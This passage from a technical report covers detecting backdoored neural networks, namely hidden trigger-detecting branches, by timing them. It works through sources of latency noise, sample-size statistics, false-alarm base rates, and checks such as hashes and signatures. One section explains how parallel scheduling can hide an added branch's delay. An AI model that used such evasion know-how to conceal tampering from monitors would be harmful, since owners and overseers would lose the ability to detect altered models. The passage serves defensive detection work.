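An update to a driver or library can change how every operation runs. The effect lasts until the next update, but it may be small. Bhimani and colleagues compared their results with tests from July 2026 that used other software versions. On a single machine, the throughput of three versions of the language model Llama-3.1-8B was within about 1% of the earlier value.

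A configuration problem made far more difference when Bhimani and colleagues split the same model across two machines. In July, the standard setup had not configured the fast connection between the machines, so the software fell back on an ordinary network protocol. With the fast connection working, the time between tokens fell by 7 to 11 milliseconds and peak throughput rose to between 1.68 and 2.58 times its earlier value. The cabling and one of the machines had also changed, but separate tests of the connection suggest that the protocol explains much of the improvement. Bhimani and colleagues warn that the fallback can happen without any message. A user would then see the model suddenly slow down for no visible reason.

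Software may also use different routines for the same model each time it starts. Libraries often contain several routines for the same operation, such as a convolution, and some libraries time the candidates on the device and keep the fastest. If two routines are almost equally fast, random variation in the timings can determine which one is kept. Bhimani and colleagues turned off a feature of this kind because differing choices on two machines could prevent the server from starting. Different choices of routine probably don't explain all of their odd launches, since in two cases the logs listed the same routines for the fast launch as for the slow ones.

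Compilers and runtimes can also make a model faster. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, removing the gaps between operations cut the running time by 3% on an L4 and 21% on an H100. The saving on the H100 was about 20 times the estimated time added by a small modification with five operations. If an update introduces such an optimization at about the same time as an attacker adds a branch, the altered model will be faster than its baseline.

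### How an optimizer can hide an added branch

Optimization can also hide a branch directly by running it in parallel with the rest of the model. Let a be the time for the original operations, b the time for the branch, and c the time to combine their results. If the device runs everything in sequence, the latency is

a + b + c.

If it runs the branch beside the original operations, the latency is

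max(a, b) + c.

When the branch runs in parallel with the model and finishes first, only the final step's time, c, adds to the latency. For a model that takes 88.2 milliseconds, a branch that takes 1 millisecond and a final step that takes 0.01 milliseconds, the latency is 89.21 milliseconds in sequence and 88.21 milliseconds in parallel.

Li and colleagues' trigger detector is well suited to running in parallel with the rest of the model, because it works directly on the input image and the model needs its result only at the very end. An optimizer can schedule it at almost any point in between. Golden and colleagues' model of training time describes the general rule that parallel work can hide a delay unless the delay is on the critical path, the longest chain of operations that have to wait for one another. A branch whose result changes an early layer is harder to hide, because all later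 layers depend on it.

Parallel execution also requires spare capacity. If the model already keeps every core busy or uses all the memory bandwidth, the branch will slow it down. A defender who controls the runtime can restrict it to one core, which adds the branch's running time back to the total. The owner of a locked device usually can't do this, but the branch still uses energy when it runs in parallel.

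### Inputs that take longer

A simple image classifier runs the same operations on every picture of a given size, but many other models do more work on some inputs than on others.

Early-exit networks contain extra classifiers partway through. If one of them is confident enough, the network returns that classifier's answer and skips the remaining layers. In *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks*, Akinsanya and Brennan (2024) timed six kinds of networks that adapt their work to the input. When they gave photographs of skin moles to a version of the classifier AlexNet with three exits, the running times fell into three groups, containing 27%, 36% and 37% of the pictures. The running times of the ordinary AlexNet, which has no early exits, formed a single group.

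The fastest group contained mostly harmless moles, so the same network would look faster on a test set with more of them. Running time also depends on the confidence threshold, which a developer might change in a routine update. On photographs of faces, switching from a strict threshold to a lenient one cut the total running time by 26%, from 47.2 to 34.9 seconds, and lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 73.3%.

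In object detectors, the running time varies because of a step after the neural network. The network often draws several overlapping boxes around one object, and a filter keeps the best box for each object. Biton, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *The Adversarial Implications of Variable-Time Inference*, timed both parts of the detector YOLOv3 on 1,500 images with up to 50 objects. The network's time stayed constant, while the filter's time rose linearly with the number of objects. For images of single objects, the correlation between the filter's time and the number of boxes was 0.83.

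Biton and colleagues also found that an outsider can separate the network's running time from the filter's by timing the model on an all-black image. Such an image contains no objects, so the filter has almost nothing to do, and the total is close to the network's own time. A defender could do the same. Li and colleagues' branch would still run on black images, so the measurement would include the time it adds.

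The running time of even a standard layer can depend on the input data. Max pooling, for example, shrinks an image by keeping only the largest number in each small window. *Whispering MLaaS* (Shukla, Alam and colleagues, 2023) examined PyTorch code in which the processor goes through each window and updates a stored maximum whenever it meets a larger number. The sequence 2, 5, 9 requires three updates, while 9, 5, 2 requires only one. In the paper's small test network, pooling took about 25% of the running time.

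Shukla and colleagues tested whether pictures from different categories had different average running times. The averages differed for 42 of 45 pairs of categories on an Intel Xeon processor, for 37 on an Intel i7, and for 38 when four processes shared a core. These counts come from a statistical test on many repetitions, which can detect very small differences, so a defender can't tell from them how many milliseconds the averages differ by.

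Replacing max pooling with average pooling, which has no such branch in its code, reduced the share of separable pairs for that layer to less than half. Shukla and colleagues regard this as chance level. But their threshold is so strict that chance alone should separate almost no pairs, so slow changes in clock speed or temperature may have contributed to the results.

Very small numbers can also slow a model, but this is rarer. Computers store numbers close to zero, such as 10⁻³¹⁸, in a "subnormal" form that some processors handle slowly. In *Subnormal Number Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks*, Berrios built artificial neurons with eight weights, each either 0 or 1, and sent them an input containing one such number. A weight of 1 passed the number on and slowed the following additions, while a weight of 0 removed it. The difference in running time became visible on an Intel i7 over 1,000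 queries per measurement. Ordinary photographs are unlikely to contain such inputs, and many processors have a setting that treats these numbers as zero.

Changing only a model's weights usually leaves its running time the same, but it may not when the running time depends on the data. New weights could send a picture to a different exit, produce more boxes or change the number of updates in a pooling layer, so the model could run faster or slower. The main precaution in timing tests is to give both models exactly the same inputs.

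### Delays in remote language models

A customer of a remote language model faces most of these causes at once, along with several from the service itself. The largest is often the length of the answer, since the model produces it one token at a time. On Bhimani and colleagues' desktop machine, a version of Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion weights, took 130 milliseconds per token when it served a single request. One extra token therefore added more than three times as much time as the slowest added branch. Commercial services usually run on faster hardware, but even at 10 milliseconds per token, an answer ten tokens longer takes an extra 100 milliseconds.

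Bhimani and colleagues avoided this problem by forcing every answer to a fixed length. A customer who can't do that can divide the running time by the number of tokens, preferably after subtracting the wait for the first token.

Batching with other users can matter even more. The same model reached a peak of 81.6 tokens per second on one machine, in total across all requests. In most of the tests, the peak came with 64 requests at once. If it did here too, each request received about 1.3 tokens per second, compared with 7.7 for a request on its own. This sixfold gap somewhat overstates the effect on writing speed, because the total includes time spent reading prompts. Load also follows daily and weekly patterns, so an average over one busy afternoon is biased, and more queries that afternoon won't remove the bias.

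Caching mainly affects the wait for the first token. A service can store its intermediate results for a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same text. Qwen3.6-27B read about 1,975 prompt tokens per second, so reusing the results for a prompt of 4,096 tokens could save around 2 seconds. A defender who repeats one query every week may therefore get a fast or slow response depending on what the service has kept. Bhimani and colleagues turned caching off in their tests. They also began each prompt with eight unique tokens, which customers can do too.

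Many services also use a smaller model to draft text. The small model proposes several tokens, and the large one checks them in a single pass. With four proposed tokens, one pass yields five tokens if the large model accepts all of them and only one if it rejects the first. Predictable text therefore arrives faster than unusual text. An update to the small model can change the speed even when the large model is unchanged.

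Network delay can be small by comparison. In Akinsanya and Brennan's tests, a round trip averaged 1.35 milliseconds over a local network and 13.1 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 1.1, over the public internet between New Jersey and a server about 700 miles away. Akinsanya and Brennan could still detect the differences between early and late exits by averaging ten measurements per picture and removing outliers. Averaging does not correct for a new route or a more distant data center.

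The table compares the causes. On a model that takes 100 milliseconds to run, a 1% change is 1 millisecond, which is within the 0.2 to 39 millisecond range for added branches.

| Cause | Typical size | Does averaging remove it? | How to control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter on one GPU | 1–6.5% | Mostly | Repeat the measurement |
| Unusual launch | Usually 0.4%, occasionally 9–19% | Only over several launches | Restart the program |
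| First-run warm-up | 3.9 ms (27%) in Google's example | No, only dilutes it | Discard the first runs |
| Clock speed | Up to 2.5 times on a Raspberry Pi 4, 5.9 times on a Jetson TX2 (estimates) | Not if the pace of requests differs | Fix the clock or send requests without pauses |
| Heat | Part of the 1–6.5% scatter | Only over long periods | Let the temperature settle; alternate the two models |
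| Other programs | About 4 times with four busy programs on one core (estimate) | Only brief interruptions | Stop them or record processor time |
| Differences between identical chips | 1–22%; 27.7% between the extremes of 128 GPUs | No | Use the same device for the baseline |
| Driver and library updates | About 1% in one comparison | No | Record versions; take a new baseline |
| Network setup between two machines | 7–11 ms per token | No | Check which protocol is in use |
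| Automatic choice of routines | Depends on the candidates | Only over several launches | Fix the choice |
| Compiler and runtime optimization | 3–21% | No | Use the same settings for both copies |
| Early exits | 26% between a strict and a lenient threshold | Not if the inputs or thresholds differ | Use the same inputs and threshold |
| Number of detected objects | Rises linearly with the number | Not if the pictures differ | Use the same pictures or black images |
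| Max pooling and subnormal numbers | Probably small with ordinary inputs | Not if the inputs differ | Use the same inputs; treat subnormal numbers as zero |
| Answer length | 130 ms per token on a desktop machine | Not if lengths differ systematically | Fix the length or divide by the number of tokens |
| Batching with other users | Up to about 6 times (estimate) | Only if the load is comparable | Test at many different times |
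| Caching | About 2 s for a prompt of 4,096 tokens (estimate) | No | Begin each prompt with unique text |
| Drafting by a smaller model | One to five tokens per pass with four drafted tokens | Not if the text or drafting model differs | Use similar prompts |
| Network delay | 1.35 ms locally; 13.1 ms over 700 miles, with scatter of 1.1 ms | Scatter yes, a new route no | Measure the round trip separately |

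## How many measurements does it take to see a small slowdown?

The number of measurements needed depends mostly on how large the slowdown is compared with the random variation between runs. If a run typically varies by 2 milliseconds, a defender needs fewer than 100 runs of each model to detect a slowdown of 0.9 milliseconds, but more than 1,700 to detect one of 0.2 milliseconds. Even 1,700 runs of an image classifier take only a few minutes. Lasting differences in how the two models are measured are a bigger obstacle, because extra runs don't remove them.

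To cover tampering, the equation for measured time needs a separate term for the time that an alteration adds. The time of run i is then

tᵢ = b + d + h + eᵢ,

where b is the clean model's baseline time, d the added time, h the lasting shift and eᵢ the random noise. From here on, s stands for the standard deviation of the noise, the typical distance between one run and the average.

The suspect model's mean time minus the clean model's equals the slowdown d, plus any difference between the two lasting shifts, plus the noise that averaging has not removed. We assume for now that the shifts are equal, so only noise hides d.

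### The sample-size formula

If the time of a single run has a standard deviation of s, the mean of n independent runs has a standard deviation of s/√n. The difference between two such means has a standard deviation of s√(2/n), called its standard error.

The defender reports tampering if the difference exceeds a threshold. To limit false alarms, the threshold has to be some number of standard errors above zero, z₁. To detect most real slowdowns, d has to be a further z₂ standard errors above the threshold. So the smallest slowdown that the test reliably detects is

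d = (z₁ + z₂) × s√(2/n),

and solving for n gives the standard formula for comparing two means:

n = 2s²(z₁ + z₂)²/d².

Here n is the number of runs of each model, so the whole test takes 2n runs. The false-alarm rate determines z₁, which is 1.645 for 5% and 3.090 for 0.1%. The detection rate determines z₂, which is 1.282 for 90%.

These values of z₁ apply to a one-sided test, which looks only for slowdowns. A defender who also wants to catch a faster replacement model needs a two-sided test. At a 5% false-alarm rate, z₁ is then 1.960, which raises the number of runs by about 23%.

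Because the formula squares s and d, the number of runs quadruples if the noise doubles or the slowdown halves.

### A worked example

Li and colleagues' branch added an average of 0.2 milliseconds to ResNet50's running time and 0.9 to MobileNetV2's. They reported only averages, so this example assumes a standard deviation of 2 milliseconds. That is about 2% of ResNet50's running time and 7% of MobileNetV2's, similar to the variation Golden and colleagues found on a single GPU. A defender should measure the noise on the actual device.

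With a detection rate of 90%, each model needs about this many runs:

| Increase | 5% false-alarm rate | 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 ms | 1,713 | 3,822 |
| 0.9 ms | 85 | 189 |

ResNet50 took 88.2 milliseconds per image, so 1,713 runs would take about two and a half minutes and 3,822 runs under six minutes. For MobileNetV2, 85 runs would take under three seconds. Cutting the false-alarm rate by a factor of 50, from 5% to 0.1%, only slightly more than doubles the number of runs.

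Li and colleagues averaged 64 runs. With the assumed noise, a test on 64 runs of each model would detect the 0.9-millisecond increase about 82% of the time, but the 0.2-millisecond increase only about 14% of the time.

### Why correlated runs need more measurements

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. But heat and background programs often slow several runs in a row, and the later ones then add little new information.

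Let r be the correlation between neighboring runs. If it fades steadily with distance, n runs contain about as much information as

n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent runs. With r = 0.5, the defender needs three times as many runs, or 5,139 instead of 1,713. With r = 0.9, the factor is 19 and the number rises to about 32,500.

A defender can check whether runs are correlated by grouping them into consecutive blocks of 100 and averaging each block. If the runs are independent, the block averages should vary about a tenth as much as single runs. If they vary much more, the formula underestimates how many runs are needed. Pausing between runs might reduce the correlation, but it can also let the processor drop to a lower clock speed.

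### A check against real measurements

Hua and colleagues' phone measurements give a rough idea of real noise. The seven altered versions of ResNet50 contained different hidden programs but used the same branch design, so they should have done nearly the same work for each image. Even so, their 50-run averages, in order of program size, were 412, 416, 427, 421, 416, 427 and 432 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of about 7 milliseconds.

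Averaging 50 runs divides the standard deviation of independent noise by about 7. If such noise caused all of this variation, the standard deviation of a single run would be about 52 milliseconds, or 12% of the running time. Detecting an increase of 0.2 milliseconds would then take more than a million runs of each model, or over five days of continuous running per model. Detecting an increase of 12 milliseconds, the smallest in this row, would take only about 320 runs of each, or roughly two minutes per model.

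Drift could also explain the differences. Fifty runs take only about 20 seconds, so the phone may have been warmer or busier during some sets than others. Suppose the standard deviation is 7 milliseconds for shifts between sessions and 14 milliseconds for noise within a session. The average of 50 runs from one session then has a standard deviation of 7.3 milliseconds. Increasing that to 5,000 runs in the same session only reduces it to 7.0, while averaging ten separate sessions of 50 runs reduces it to 2.3 with a tenth as many runs.

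The general formula for k sessions of m runs each is

variance of the mean = u²/k + s²/(km),

where u is the standard deviation of the lasting shift between sessions. Longer sessions increase m and so shrink only the second term. The first term shrinks only if the defender measures in more sessions, and only if the shift really changes from one session to the next. A permanently slow chip is equally slow in all of them.

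The size of the hidden program is a third possible cause. In the ResNet50 row, size and latency have a correlation of 0.71, and latency rises by about 1.6 milliseconds per megabyte. With seven points, a correlation this strong would appear by chance about 7% of the time. Unpacking a larger program kept the phone busy for up to seven seconds longer at start-up, which may have warmed the processor or filled memory, even though a larger program doesn't add operations when the network processes each image. If the researchers tested the programs in order of size, a gradual drift in latency would produce the same pattern.

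The same calculation for the other models on the phone gives a mixed picture:

| Model | Altered versions | Mean of the averages (ms) | Standard deviation of the averages (ms) | Correlation with program size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 7 | 422 | 7.3 | 0.71 |
| InceptionV3 | 7 | 543 | 13.0 | 0.85 |
| NASNetMobile | 7 | 363 | 4.5 | −0.42 |
| MobileNet | 6 | 156 | 2.2 | 0.19 |
| MobileNetV2 | 6 | 162 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
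| SqueezeNet | 5 | 66 | 3.4 | −0.21 |

Program size can't be the whole explanation, since two of the correlations are negative. Pure noise between runs doesn't fit well either, because SqueezeNet is the fastest model, yet its averages varied four times as much as MobileNetV2's. Disturbances that affected only some sets of runs seem more likely, although averages alone can't prove it.

### A procedure for comparing two models

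A fair test keeps the lasting shift the same for both models, so that it cancels out:

1. Run both models on the same machine, with the same driver, runtime and settings, and with a fixed clock speed if possible.
2. Give both models the same inputs.
3. Discard the first runs after each start.
4. Mix suspect and baseline runs in random order, and repeat the test over several restarts.
5. Compare the clean model with a second copy of itself.
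6. Choose the number of runs and the alarm threshold before timing the suspect.

The order of the runs matters because of drift. Suppose a phone gradually slows by 10 milliseconds over an hour. If the defender times the clean model for the first half hour and the suspect for the second, the suspect will appear 5 milliseconds slower even if the two are identical. Mixing the two models' runs spreads the drift almost evenly over both. Simple alternation works about as well, but a background task that happens to start on every second run would always slow the same model. Tossing a coin for the order within each pair avoids this.

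Mixing single runs of the two models requires both to be in memory, where they may compete for space. The defender can instead switch between the models after each short block of runs and treat each block as one measurement. The owner of a locked device has to run a second device beside it, at the same temperature and with the same pictures. This doesn't remove the difference between their chips.

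The defender can test the procedure by comparing the clean model with itself. The true difference is zero, so every alarm is false. The defender can also add an artificial delay of 0.2 milliseconds to one copy and count how often the test detects it. These trials provide a measured value to replace the assumed 2 milliseconds, and they reveal problems that the formula leaves out.

The defender has to fix the threshold in advance, because anyone who keeps measuring until the difference looks large will eventually get that result by chance. If several tests are necessary, the simplest correction is to divide the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of tests.

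*Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes ServiceLab, a system Meta uses to compare old and new versions of its software before release. A single trial takes more than an hour on average, so ServiceLab runs many trials in parallel on different servers. After millions of experiments, the researchers found that timings from two servers varied about as much as timings from one if the servers had the same instance type (the cloud's hardware category), processor architecture, operating system kernel version and data center region. Turbo mode, which temporarily raises the clock speed, also had to be off. The make and speed of the memory mattered less.

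With these controls and repeated trials, ServiceLab aims to detect slowdowns as small as 0.01% in large services. But Sinha and colleagues' tests showed that two GPUs of the same type may not be interchangeable, so using one machine is still safer.

Phones are harder to control than servers. Facebook, now Meta, built MobileLab to test its phone apps in a more predictable environment than its earlier methods provided. It detects changes as small as 1% for many measures. For ResNet50, a 1% threshold would be 4 milliseconds on Hua and colleagues' phone, where the branch added at least 12. On Li and colleagues' computer, it would be about 0.9 milliseconds, more than four times the increase they reported. MobileLab is designed to find accidental slowdowns in ordinary software, so its 1% is only a guide to what careful phone measurements can achieve.

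### Mean, median and minimum

The mean uses every run, which makes it efficient when the noise has no extreme values, but a few extreme runs can distort it. If a background task delays one run in 100 by 200 milliseconds, the mean rises by 2 milliseconds, ten times the increase that Li and colleagues' branch caused in ResNet50.

The median, the middle value when all runs are in order, barely changes in this case. But with normally distributed noise, it needs about 57% more runs than the mean to reach the same precision, or roughly 2,690 instead of 1,713.

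The minimum running time works well if disturbances can only slow a run down, because the fastest run is then the one with the least interference. But it depends on a single measurement, so a brief rise in clock speed can make it misleadingly low. More runs also give more chances of an unusually fast one, so both models need the same number of runs.

The minimum can also miss an added branch. If the device sometimes runs the branch on an idle core, the fastest run will probably be one in which the branch caused no delay. The mean would still include the slower runs. A defender could report all three values, as long as they choose beforehand which one can trigger an alarm.

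Wang and colleagues found no single statistical method that worked for every service, because unusual runs follow different patterns in different programs. ServiceLab tries several methods on past data and selects the one with the best balance of missed slowdowns and false alarms. A defender could similarly choose between the mean and the median by testing both on runs of the clean model with and without an artificial delay.

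### Rank tests

A rank test sorts the runs of both models together from fastest to slowest and checks whether the suspect's runs tend to come later. A run delayed by two seconds then counts only as the slowest run, however far it is from the others. If the noise is normally distributed, the Mann–Whitney test, the most common rank test, needs only about 5% more runs than a comparison of means.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two models' entire distributions of running times. For every possible time, it calculates the share of each model's runs that were faster, then finds the largest gap between the two shares. It can detect a branch that slows only some runs, but it is usually less sensitive to a small, constant delay.

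Neither test corrects for drift. If a whole session was slow, all its runs will have high ranks, and thousands of such runs will produce a statistically significant but wrong result. The defender can avoid this by averaging the runs in each session and ranking the averages. A few sessions are enough if the difference is clear. With three sessions of each model, the false-alarm rate is 5%, the probability that all three suspect sessions would be slowest by chance. A rate below 0.1% requires at least seven sessions of each model.

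Hua and colleagues' results allow a rough test of this kind. Across six models, they reported 38 averages for altered versions, and every one was higher than the average for the corresponding original. If the branch made no difference and the order were random, the chance of the original being fastest for all six models would be about 1 in 150,000. So the branch probably slowed the phone, even though the averages were noisy. The calculation would not hold if the researchers had timed all the originals first, on a cool phone. It also uses results from six models, but the owner of a device usually has only one to check.

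### Tests that watch for a lasting change

An owner who measures a device every day can look for the moment when it becomes slower. A common method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small excesses over time. Let xⱼ be the average on day j, b the clean average, and a an allowance, usually half the slowdown that the owner wants to detect. The running total is

Cⱼ = max(0, Cⱼ₋₁ + xⱼ − b − a),

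and the owner raises an alarm when it exceeds a fixed limit.

Suppose the clean average is 400 milliseconds, the allowance is 6 and the limit is 25. If an alteration slows the model by 12 milliseconds, the total grows by about 6 a day and passes the limit on the fifth day. A single hot day that adds 20 milliseconds raises the total by 14, and it returns to zero within three normal days.

This method suits small, permanent slowdowns because the evidence accumulates across days with different conditions. The limit accounts for repeated checks, so the owner can check every day without exceeding the planned false-alarm rate. However, a software update can also cause a permanent change, and the first measurements must come before any tampering.

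### An audit of remote language models

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether 17 language-model providers used caching to speed up repeated prompts and whether they shared the stored results between customers. The tests relied only on response times, which a customer can measure. Sharing results is a privacy risk because a fast response may reveal that someone else recently sent the same text.

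The researchers compared the response times of two kinds of request. The first was a prompt of 5,000 random letters that the service had almost certainly never received. The second was a prompt with the same text or the same beginning as one they had already sent up to 25 times so that the service could store it. They limited the answer to one token so that its length did not vary.

Gu and colleagues collected 250 timings for each kind of request, in random order, and compared them with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If the service stored nothing, both sets of timings should have the same distribution. They set the significance threshold at 10⁻⁸, or one false alarm in 100 million tests on services without caching, and divided it among the tests when they ran several on one service.

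The audit detected caching at 8 of the 17 providers, and at 7 of those 8, different customers shared the stored results. For two models whose providers documented how widely they shared results, the audit found the documented level of sharing. At least five providers changed their systems or documentation after the researchers contacted them.

The test needed only ordinary accounts, including a separate one to check for sharing between customers. Some services also reported their own processing time, but a clock on the customer's side was sufficient. Each test used 500 timings, 250 of which needed 25 preparatory requests each, for a total of 6,750 requests and about 34 million tokens. For the chat models, one test cost between $1.69 and $8.44.

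The audit also missed DeepSeek's caching. DeepSeek had documented it, and the service's responses confirmed that it had reused stored text, but Gu and colleagues found no significant difference in the times. Failing to detect a difference is therefore weak evidence that none exists, even when a test has a very low false-alarm rate.

Caching also had a much larger effect than most added branches. In examples from one of OpenAI's models, fast responses mostly took 32 to 40 milliseconds and ordinary ones about 75 to 130. Shorter prompts made the difference harder to detect, and in preliminary experiments the researchers couldn't reliably detect one additional stored token. On Bhimani and colleagues' desktop machine, reading one prompt token took about half a millisecond, which is in the range of the delay from Li and colleagues' branch. Commercial services are usually faster, so the time saved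 by storing one more token may have been smaller. The measurement was also hard to repeat, because each attempt stored the prompt.

Gu and colleagues could produce both conditions on the same service, minutes apart, by choosing what to send, so server load and network delay affected both kinds of request equally. A customer who suspects tampering can't make the same comparison, because they can't ask the service to run the clean model for every second query.

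### How Meta finds very small slowdowns

Meta's FBDetect looks for slowdowns in software that is already in use. *FBDetect* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the system detects increases in processor use as small as 0.005% of a service's total processor time. For example, it could detect a rise from 50% to 50.005%.

In one of the paper's simulations, processor use on a single server had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. By the sample-size formula, a defender would need about 69 million independent measurements before the change and as many after it to detect an increase of 0.005 percentage points with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% detection rate.

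FBDetect reduces the noise by measuring individual functions, the small units of a program, so that the rest of the program no longer adds noise. If one function uses 0.1% of the total processor time, an increase of 0.005 percentage points is a 5% increase for that function. In the simplest case, with 1,000 functions that vary independently and by the same amount, each has a thousandth of the total variance, so the number of measurements needed falls by a factor of 1,000. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that real functions don't meet these assumptions, but they estimate that their methods reduce the variance by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

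Even then, FBDetect needs a lot of data. Meta's largest platform for PHP programs runs on more than half a million servers. FBDetect records which functions are active on each server once a minute, which gives at least 120 million samples in four hours. It compares these four hours with the previous ten days and uses another six hours to check whether the change lasts. For a billing service with 16 servers, it takes a sample every second and compares a full day with the previous two weeks. The smallest change it can detect there is 0.5%, a hundred times larger than on the PHP platform.

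Most changes the system initially finds are temporary. In one month, it found 3.96 million possible change points on the PHP platform, and a filter for temporary changes removed 99.7% of them. An early version of this filter looked for a later change in the opposite direction, but it could wrongly remove a real slowdown that was followed by a brief dip. The current version also compares the pattern of values after the change with earlier patterns.

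After all filters, FBDetect reported 217 slowdowns on the platform that month. Developers gave a clear verdict on 70 of them, judging 49 real and 21 false. In 15 of the false cases, programmers had only moved code from one function to another, so one function became slower while the total stayed the same.

FBDetect depends on Meta being able to see inside its own programs, know when its developers changed them, and combine measurements from a whole fleet. The owner of a single locked camera sees only the total running time. Yoon and colleagues also say that tools for observing GPUs are less mature, and they leave detecting slowdowns in GPU training to future work. A developer with many identical devices could adopt parts of the method, such as waiting to see whether a slowdown lasts. But FBDetect looks for accidental slowdowns, and Yoon and colleagues did not test it against an attacker who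 tries to keep the added work below the threshold.

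## How many alarms would be false, and what can confirm one?

If tampering is rare, almost every alarm from a timing check will be false, even if the check seldom goes wrong. A company that checks 10,000 cameras every day with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would get about ten false alarms a day. If attackers have altered one camera in 100,000, this fleet most likely contains no altered camera. An alarm is therefore only a reason to investigate. To confirm or rule out tampering, the company needs other evidence, such as a comparison of files, graphs or answers.

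### The base-rate calculation

Let p be the share of devices that attackers have altered, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are true is then

pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

If one in 100,000 devices is altered, a fleet of a million has 10 altered devices, and a test with a 90% detection rate finds 9 of them. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the test also raises about 1,000 false alarms on the other 999,990 devices. Only about 9 of the 1,009 alarms, or 0.9%, are true.

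| Altered devices | True alarms if F = 0.1% | True alarms if F = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 99.9% |

The result depends heavily on p, which has no reliable estimate and differs between defenders. An owner who bought a used camera from a dubious seller might put the chance of tampering at 1 in 100, and for that owner the same alarm would be strong evidence.

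If one device in 100,000 is altered, half of the alarms will be true only if the false-alarm rate is about one in 111,000 checks. At that rate, the sample-size formula, which assumes normally distributed noise, requires only about 6,200 runs of each model to detect a slowdown of 0.2 milliseconds, instead of 3,822. Real running times have many more extreme values than a normal curve predicts, so a false-alarm rate this low is believable only if somebody has tested it on real devices.

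### When a second check helps

The company could check every suspicious device again and act only on a second alarm. If the errors of the two checks are independent, about one of the 1,000 false alarms in a million devices would be repeated, along with 8.1 of the 9 true ones. Of the repeated alarms, 89% would then be true.

But errors with a lasting cause repeat. A camera with a slow chip will fail the second check for the same reason as the first. If a tenth of the false alarms have such causes, about 101 false alarms remain after the second check, and only 7% of the remaining alarms are true.

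A second check is therefore more useful under different conditions. The company can restart the device, repeat the test on another day, or compare the device's running times with its own earlier ones instead of another device's. Repeating the test an hour later mainly rules out brief interruptions.

Checking daily also creates more chances for error. If each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a clean device has a 31% chance of at least one in a year, and the fleet of 10,000 produces about 3,650 false alarms in that time.

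### Real slowdowns without tampering

The false-alarm rate that a defender chooses for a statistical test covers only false alarms in which random noise looks like a slowdown. A driver update may also cause a real slowdown, which the test correctly detects, but the alarm is still false if nobody has tampered with the model.

Developers judged 49 of 70 slowdown reports from Meta's FBDetect to be real, which is a good result for a tool that looks for inefficient code. Presumably none of the 49 was an attack, so all 70 would have been false alarms for a defender looking for tampering.

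Updates also affect many devices at once. A driver that slows every camera by 3% could set off 10,000 alarms on the day the company installs it. A slowdown on every device right after an update probably comes from the update, but the update may still be malicious. The XZ backdoor arrived in official releases of a library, so an administrator could have correctly traced the slow logins to the new version and still missed the attack.

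A defender can help rule out false alarms by also timing a similar, trusted network that an attacker has no reason to touch. If an update slows both networks by 3%, the likely cause is a general change in the driver. If only the model slows down, the defender should look further, though the update may have changed a routine that only this model uses.

### Renewing the baseline

After an update, the old baseline no longer describes how fast a clean model runs. Keeping it causes false alarms if the update slows the device and missed tampering if the update speeds it up. The defender therefore needs new measurements. But if an attacker has already altered the model, the new baseline will describe the altered model, and every later check will compare that model with itself.

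The safest baseline is a clean copy of the model rather than a list of old running times, because a defender can run the copy again at any time. The developer stores a copy with a known hash and, after each device update, times both it and the suspect model on that device.

The owner of a locked camera has no such copy, but can time the camera immediately before and after an update and keep a second camera on the old software for a while. If both cameras' timings change, the weather or the test setup may be the cause. If only the updated camera's timing changes, the update is the cause, but the owner can't tell from the timing whether it added a new driver or a new branch.

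Renewing the baseline automatically is even riskier. If a system replaces its baseline every week and raises an alarm at an increase of 3 milliseconds, an attacker with repeated access could add 1 millisecond a week and reach 12 after three months without an alarm. The defender can prevent this by keeping the first baseline, also checking the total change since then, and recording how much each update contributed.

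### What a clean record proves

A vendor may report that a detector raised no false alarms in its tests. How much this proves depends on the number of tests. If the true false-alarm rate is F, the probability of no false alarm in n independent checks of clean models is (1 − F)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of F at which this probability falls to 5%:

F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 100 clean checks without an alarm, the true rate could still be 3%. It takes about 3,000 such checks to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and 333,000 to show it is below one in 111,000.

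The checks also have to be independent. Three hundred checks on each of ten cameras make 3,000 checks, but if false alarms come mostly from slow chips, the test has covered only ten cases. The exact upper limit for ten cases is 26%. A one-week test also can't show how the detector reacts to driver updates if there were none that week.

The same rule applies to detection rates. A detector that finds all 1,000 altered models in a test could still miss up to 0.3% of similar ones, and it may miss far more of a kind the test did not include.

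### Evidence that can confirm an alarm

The checks that could settle an alarm differ in the access they need and the alterations they reveal.

| Check | Access needed | What it can reveal | Likely false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | The model file and the correct hash | Any change to the file | Format conversion, new metadata |
| Signature | The file, its signature and the publisher's public key | Any change since signing | Conversion after signing |
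| Comparison with a trusted graph | Both graphs | Added, removed or rerouted operations | Different converter or compiler settings |
| Inspection without a trusted graph | The suspect graph or its code | Unusual structures | Unusual but harmless designs |
| Test inputs | The model's answers and the correct ones | Changed weights | Rounding differences, approved updates |

#### Hashes and signatures

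A hash is the quickest check for anyone who can read the model file. If it matches the original file's hash, that rules out changes to both the weights and the graph. The defender should compute it with trusted software, ideally after copying the file to another machine, because malicious code on the device could return the expected value.

A hash is only useful if the defender knows the correct one, and digital signatures solve that problem. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the hash came from the publisher. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, published a specification for signing machine-learning models. The signature covers a list of hashes, one for each file in the model, so it also protects configuration files.

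A valid signature does not prove that the model was clean when the publisher signed it. For example, a signature on the official XZ releases would not have exposed the backdoor inside them. A signature also does not cover anything that happens afterwards in the compiler or runtime.

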